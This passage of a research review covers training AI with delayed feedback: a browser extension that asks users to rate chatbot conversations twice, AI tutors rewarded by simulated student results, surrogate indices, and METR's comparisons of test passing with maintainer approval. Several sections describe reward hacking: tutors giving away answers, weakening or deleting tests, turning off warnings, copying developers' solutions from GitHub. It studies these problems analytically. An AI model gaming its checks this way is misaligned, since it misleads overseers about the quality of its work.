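Feedback based on real consequences avoids the simulator's mistakes, but it requires a way to detect when those consequences have happened. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a browser extension, BITE, that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. The first request appears when a conversation falls into one of nine topics, such as travel or homework. The second appears when the user opens a Gmail message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. Someone who asked ChatGPT for holiday ideas might see the second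 request when they open a hotel confirmation.

This trigger will miss many consequences. BITE divides the number of words that appear in both texts by the number of different words in the two combined, and the result must exceed 0.5. If a conversation contains 300 different words and the confirmation email contains only 60, the score can't exceed 0.2, even if every word in the email also appeared in the conversation. A matching email also doesn't show that the user followed the advice.

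BITE stores on the user's own computer the sites they visit, the page titles and the times of the visits. Along with the second rating, it requests the records for the period between the conversation and the email, and users can refuse each time.

In a two-week trial, BITE recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed between the two ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on ChatGPT's word, then discovered that the policy no longer applied, which a rating at the end of the conversation could not have taken into account.

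The fall in trust is weak evidence of a general pattern. It was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities compared (p = 0.045). With five independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The trial also had no group that rated conversations again without a related email, so rating twice may have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them warier of the chatbot's praise.

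BITE has not been tested as a training method. It doesn't update any model, and it leaves open which of the two ratings a developer should trust.

### Rewarding what learners can do afterwards

Even a rating given with hindsight doesn't measure how well people perform without the AI. A more direct approach is to test learners after the AI has helped them and base the AI's reward on their results.

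Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small AI tutor using a simulated student, which was another language model. After each conversation, the student tried the same mathematics problem again. The tutor's reward was the share of attempts that succeeded, minus a penalty if AI judges rejected the teaching, for example because the tutor had given away the answer.

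The student could still see the conversation during the test, so the tutor could raise its success rate by telling it the answer. Without a penalty for giving away the solution, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a penalty of 0.75, the success rate rose by 25.3 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 10.6% of conversations. For example, if telling always led to success and guiding did so 60% of the time, the tutor would earn an average of 1 for telling and 0.6 for guiding without the penalty. The penalty would reduce the reward for telling to 0.25, which is less than the reward for guiding.

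*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded a tutor for an even earlier result, the predicted chance that a simulated student's next reply would be correct. The tutor raised this chance mainly by setting more manageable tasks, such as dividing $50 by 2 instead of working out a shop's whole profit. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor could also earn this reward by asking questions too easy to teach anything.

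Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, made the test harder to cheat. Their simulated student had to solve a new problem that used the same method, and it could see only what it had written itself, not what the tutor had said. They measured its gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

A student who improves from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25. The tutor received this gain as its reward only if it made no factual errors and did not give the student the solution.

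Without those two conditions, rewarding later success was not enough to make the tutor teach. When the researchers removed them, the tutor gave the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, but the student's gain barely changed (0.23 instead of 0.25). This comparison used one training run per version of the smallest tutor, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The simulated student did about as well when it copied the method into its notes as when it worked the method out. People may learn less from copying. In the fractions experiments, those who asked GPT-5 for answers later solved fewer problems alone than those who asked for hints. The simulated student lacks this weakness, which researchers want the tutor to allow for.

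The length of the training exercise also affected the tutor's behavior. In the largest version, the share of the tutor's moves that asked the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, but the tutor stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and each exercise covered only one.

These three tutors were trained without real students, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leave a delayed test and trials with real students to future work. Research on real learners is also limited. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found much less evidence on human learning than on teaching style, and the least on whether learning lasts or carries over to new problems.

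Some earlier systems did learn from real people. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie et al., 2023) describes one used with children. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024) describes one used with adults who were choosing exercise plans. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one that set Python problems for students in Taipei.

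| Study | Learners | What the software chose | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, first study | 326 children | A hint, a guiding question or encouragement | Mainly the gain from a test before to a test after | Gain of 0.85 points out of 8, against 0.43 in the control group (not significant) |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 316 and 964 adults | The kind of AI advice to show | Accuracy on later questions without AI | More learning than with software trained for immediate accuracy, but only in one group in the first experiment |
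| Chung and colleagues | 770 high school students | The difficulty of the next problem | Estimated mastery of the topic | Unaided exam scores 0.15 standard deviations higher after five months |

Buçinca and colleagues offer the closest comparison of early and late signals, because they trained the same kind of software on each. Software trained to improve people's immediate accuracy did so in both experiments. Software trained to improve their learning helped only people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking, and the second experiment didn't replicate that result. The researchers attribute this partly to a weak signal and the lack of any kind of advice that reliably helps people learn.

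The Taipei trial has the best result, but it didn't use the exam for training. The software estimated mastery from early signs that might predict exam results, such as how many serious attempts a student needed and what the student asked the chatbot. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial shows the benefit of choosing suitable problems, not of training a chatbot to answer differently.

### Obstacles to using later feedback

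A company with millions of users may be able to collect enough ratings to train an assistant. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train each of theirs. BITE's users each supplied about nine pairs of ratings in two weeks, so about 1,100 people could supply 10,000 pairs in the same time. Results from exams taken without AI and a year of maintenance records are much harder to collect than ratings.

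It is also hard to tell which answer caused a later result. Suppose a program's maintenance cost depends equally on 100 unrelated changes. Each change then explains only 1% of the variation in cost, and training may reward a bad change because the rest of the program is good. The shopping experiments avoided this problem because one conversation led to one purchase.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI trained for people's long-term well-being, discusses a partial remedy in which developers train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, then use its predictions as earlier feedback. They would still need enough real outcomes to train the predictor. A company could also randomly assign different assistants to teams and compare the teams' maintenance costs a year later. That would show which assistant was better on average, but not which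 of its answers to reinforce.

If feedback takes six months to arrive, the company may already have replaced the model it describes. Cursor, for example, could run more than 870 of its five-hour training rounds in that time. Training on the old feedback may then penalize habits that the current model no longer has. The feedback can still be useful if the same mistakes keep causing problems. For example, a company could train a reward model on last year's outages to give lower scores to the kinds of code that caused them.

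Privacy limits what companies can learn, because finding out whether advice about a job or a marriage worked means following part of someone's life after the conversation. BITE's separate requests for consent are a reasonable safeguard, though three of its eight users wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. People who agree to share may also differ from those who refuse, and training would then favour what works for those who agree. Anderson and colleagues suggest voluntary follow-ups after days or weeks. Developers would first use the responses to evaluate models, and would later train on them only if the measures prove valid.

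### What if the user wants the answer now?

There is a good case for giving people what they ask for. A developer whose website crashes at three in the morning needs a fix, not a lesson. Adults usually know more than an AI company about their deadlines and which skills they want to keep. An assistant that withholds answers for users' own good may be wrong about what is good for them, and they can switch to one that provides the answers.

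Withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning either. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash gave away fewer than 1% of solutions, but the simulated student's success rate rose by only 4.3 points.

Anderson and colleagues reply that what people want in the moment is not all they want. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. Each comforting answer seems harmless, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. They propose that AI providers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule it at any time.

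Making the mode optional answers much of the paternalism objection, because people can ask for a coach before they are tempted by a quick answer. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels would still steer people. An optional mode would also fail to reach those who don't realise they need it.

They would keep immediate preference as the goal for coding and other productivity tasks. That exemption seems too broad, because developers who want code quickly usually also want it to keep working. Training on later failures would help with that without making them wait longer for the code.

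The real conflict is over skill, because a quick answer may prevent learning. For most working adults, the better default is probably to give the answer and offer coaching to those who want it. A school has more reason to make that choice for its students, because they solve practice problems in order to learn.

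## Which early measurements predict later outcomes?

The best-supported early predictor of later problems in AI-written code is a failure in one of the project's earlier tests, though the evidence covers only the next task or two. A short test without AI predicts a person's later skill better than their performance with AI does. There is much less evidence for other early measurements, such as a maintainer's approval. Any of these measurements may stop predicting later outcomes once developers train a model to do well on it.

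A *surrogate* is an early measurement that people use in place of a later outcome. A good one would remove much of the wait for feedback. If today's test results reliably predicted next year's maintenance costs, a company could train on the test results instead of waiting a year.

### What makes a good surrogate?

Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer drug trial that measures survival can take years, so researchers would like to judge the drugs by whether tumours shrink. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argues that a surrogate measure like this must do more than correlate with survival. It must predict the later outcome, and among patients with the same surrogate result, the choice of treatment must make no further difference to that outcome.

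Suppose two drugs each shrink tumours in 60% of patients, but one also damages the heart. Among patients whose tumours shrink, more die on the drug that damages the heart. Tumour shrinkage is therefore not a valid surrogate for comparing these drugs, even if patients whose tumours shrink generally live longer.

A surrogate can also work for one comparison and fail for another. In one of Prentice's examples, blood pressure might predict heart disease well enough to compare two blood pressure drugs, but not two drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a count of static-analysis warnings might be good enough to compare two autocomplete tools but not to compare autocomplete with an agent that writes whole programs.

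Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify, and that they are equivalent to his formal definition only when the outcomes have two possible values, such as alive or dead.

### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several into a single prediction of the later outcome. The method uses past records that contain both early measurements and later outcomes, along with a new experiment whose later outcomes haven't happened yet.

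1. From the past records, researchers learn the average later outcome (Y) for people with given early measurements (S) and given characteristics before treatment (X), such as age:

   h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

2. They use h to predict the later outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. They compare the average prediction in the two groups:

   estimated long-run effect = average h in the treated group − average h in the control group

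If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimate depends on two main assumptions. The first, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the later outcome only through what the early measurements capture. The second, *comparability*, is that the link between the early measurements and the later outcome is the same in the experiment as in the past records. Researchers can't test either assumption with those two datasets alone.

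Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them using records of 13,725 people from three other places.

| Early results used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years |
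|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | +4.9 points | +1.1 points |
| First 18 months | +11.7 points | +6.1 points |
| First 3 years | +10.8 points | +6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so extrapolating from the first 18 months would have given nearly twice the true figure. Some companies make a similar assumption. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls a short-run effect an "autosurrogate" when it is used to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes after being multiplied by a conversion factor.

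The close match after 18 months is encouraging, but the researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough only because they already knew the long-term effect. With only three months of data, they would have predicted a much smaller effect. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library that records which early measurements have predicted later outcomes for which kinds of programme.

The researchers also used the full data to check the assumptions. With 18 months of results, surrogacy held up reasonably well, but comparability did not. People in Riverside had slightly lower employment over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. When the researchers dropped surrogacy, the same 18 months of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

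### How AI can break the link

Suppose past records show that students who score 10 points higher on practice problems score 5 points higher on the exam. A school then introduces an AI assistant, and the average practice score rises from 50 to 74. With a single early measurement and a straight-line link, the surrogate index is the slope times the change:

predicted exam gain = 0.5 × (74 − 50) = 12 points

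The scores and the slope are invented, but the 48% rise in practice scores is what Bastani and colleagues found when Turkish students used ordinary GPT-4. The students' exam scores then fell, although an evaluator who relied on the index would have predicted a large benefit.

Practice scores were no longer a reliable surrogate for exam results once students could use AI. Before AI, a student who scored 74 in practice could usually solve most of the problems, but with AI, a student could get the same score by copying. Two students with the same practice score could therefore do very differently on the exam. Practice scores might still have predicted exam results as well as before for students without AI.

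Adding another early measurement can improve the prediction. Suppose the school also gives a five-minute quiz without AI, and past records show that the practice score adds nothing to the prediction once the quiz score is known. If a 10-point difference in quiz scores goes with a 5-point difference in exam scores, and the average quiz score falls from 50 to 44, the index now predicts a loss of 3 exam points.

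Athey and colleagues make the same argument about advertising. Clicks may predict sales as long as adverts are informative, but a misleading headline can raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would probably reduce the error.

An index can also miss a benefit, as one based only on the grades of the Middlebury students' first essays would have done.

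Hidden differences between people or teams can also make an index misleading, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses. Suppose careful teams pass more tests and also write better documentation, but only the documentation lowers their maintenance costs. Past records would link passing tests with low maintenance costs, but an AI tool that only helped teams pass tests would not lower those costs.

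*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) proposes learning the link between early measurements and later outcomes from many past experiments instead of ordinary records. If the tools that improved test results in randomized trials also lowered maintenance costs, the documentation problem could not explain the pattern. However, this requires many experiments that ran long enough to measure maintenance costs.

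### Does passing tests mean that code is acceptable?

Developers often train coding models on test results, so it matters whether a project would accept code that passes the tests. METR has twice compared test results with whether a project would accept the code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

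Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a pull request that had passed. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so the agent's code could still have been a useful start. These times are rough guesses, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

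In the larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The five models that wrote the code ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that these projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted the AI results by dividing each model's acceptance rate by this figure. For example, a model whose attempts maintainers would accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

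After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

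The agents were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they couldn't revise their code after feedback, which human contributors usually can do. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, since all four passing pull requests from 2025 lacked tests. Current models may do better, because the newest model in the comparison dates from 2025 and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes fast progress since then.

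Tests can also reject valid code because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns, developers often write them to check one particular solution. Such rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed AI code that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only one of 27 issues.

### Is a maintainer's approval a better signal?

A maintainer can notice tangled code that no test would catch, so approval ought to predict how easy code will be to maintain better than passing tests does. But maintainers give that approval before anyone has had to maintain the code. METR put the pull requests in private copies of the projects, and nobody maintained the code afterwards, so the comparison can't show whether the code that maintainers preferred would have been easier to maintain.

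Approval is also inconsistent, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously merged. Some of those rejections may reflect the artificial setting, in which maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks.

In ordinary use, approval depends partly on the task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their attempts to improve performance. At those rates, an agent that split its work equally between the two would have about 70% of its changes merged. If it switched to nine documentation changes for every performance change, its merge rate would rise to 81% even if its work got no better.

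Code can also go unmerged for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 agent-written fixes and found that workflow and timing, as well as failed tests and incomplete work, kept some from being merged.

Maintainers also do not always reward careful testing. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) found that 80.2% of 86,156 changes that agents made to test files contained weak checks or no explicit ones. For instance, a test might run a tax calculation without checking the answer, so it would pass unless the program crashed. Pull requests with strong checks did, however, have 28% higher odds of being merged, after adjusting for size, task and other differences.

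*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found no such link among fixes meant to make code run faster. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. A model trained on approval might therefore learn to add tests that look reassuring but check little.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares seven early measurements. "Untested" means that the studies discussed so far did not test the link, though other researchers may have.

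| Early measurement | Delay | Later outcome it predicts | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the current tests | Minutes | Maintainers' approval, but only partly; maintenance effort untested | Write code that works only for the tested cases |
| Passing all earlier tests | Minutes to hours | An agent's success on the next one or two tasks; maintenance by people untested | Delete or weaken old tests |
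| Few warnings and low complexity | Minutes | Complexity: lines added the next month, in He and colleagues' model; maintenance hours untested for both | Turn off warnings, or split functions without simplifying them |
| Maintainer acceptance | Hours to weeks | Untested | Choose easy tasks and add tests that check little |
| Edit persistence | Often within an hour at Cursor | Untested | Avoid risky edits, as Composer did by asking questions |
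| Code survival | Months | Untested | Write code that nobody uses or dares to change |
| Unassisted test scores | Minutes to a week | Benefits a day or a week later; skill after months untested | Teach the answers to the test |

Among the code measurements, passing all earlier tests has the best evidence, which comes from Pan and colleagues' experiment with sequences of three tasks. The best combination of system and model completed all three tasks with every earlier test still passing in only 24% of sequences, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

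However, changing something that predicts later outcomes may not improve them. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that Pan and colleagues compared code that happened to pass with code that failed, and did not repair a random selection of the failures. The experiment therefore can't show how much agents would gain from repairs. Fixing an earlier mistake should help when the next task depends on the faulty code, but some failures may only be a sign that a project is difficult.

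Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to do better on the next task starting from their own working code than from the developers' code if their earlier change had already touched the functions the next task needed. But the researchers identified those functions from the developers' solution to the next task, so nobody could use this finding to predict success when the agent first writes the code.

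An early test taken without AI measures the same skill as a later one. In the Middlebury and cover-letter experiments, the benefits were about as large after a delay as on the day itself, so a same-day test may be a reasonable guide to performance the following week. It is less clear whether early losses also last.

### Why a good predictor can stop working

When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Past records show how an early measure correlated with the later outcome when nobody was training a model to raise the measure, so they don't account for reward hacking.

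Suppose in past projects, every 10-point drop in a complexity score saved 2 hours of maintenance a month, because teams lowered the score by simplifying their logic. A company then trains a model to lower the score, and it falls by 40 points. Simpler logic accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 30 come from moving complicated rules into a settings file that the scoring tool doesn't read. Based on the past projects, the company would expect to save 8 hours a month, but it saves only 2.

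Something similar can happen even without training. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, most of the models reduced erosion mainly by splitting up functions. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the developers' own solution on GitHub several times. METR excluded those attempts, but an automatic reward could have counted them as successes.

Training can also produce early measurements unlike any in the past records. If no earlier project had fewer than five warnings per thousand lines, the records can't show what happens when a model reduces that number to zero. As part of their comparability assumption, Athey and colleagues require the past data to contain cases with early measurements like those in the experiment.

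By Prentice's reasoning, each newly trained model is a new treatment, so a measurement that ranked last year's models correctly may misrank this year's, particularly if the company trained this year's models on it. Using a measurement once to choose among three finished models is much safer, because the measurement then has no effect on how those models were trained.

Even a simple choice can go wrong when it depends on early results alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave good estimates of effects on 18-month revenue after just the first month. But choosing whom to target based on revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. A discount, for example, might lower a customer's payments this month but keep them subscribed for another year.

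As a precaution, a company could train on tests and keep a second measurement, such as blind reviews by maintainers, out of training as a check. If test scores rose by 20 points while approval rose by 2, the tests would no longer be a good guide to approval. METR's data provide weak evidence of this problem. Test scores improved by 9.6 percentage points a year more than maintainers' adjusted approval, but the difference was smaller and far from statistically significant among models that were the best available at release.

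The second measurement can also become a worse predictor of later outcomes if a company keeps choosing whichever training method scores best on it. The company would then need to track a random sample of each new model's code for long enough to see what it costs to maintain.
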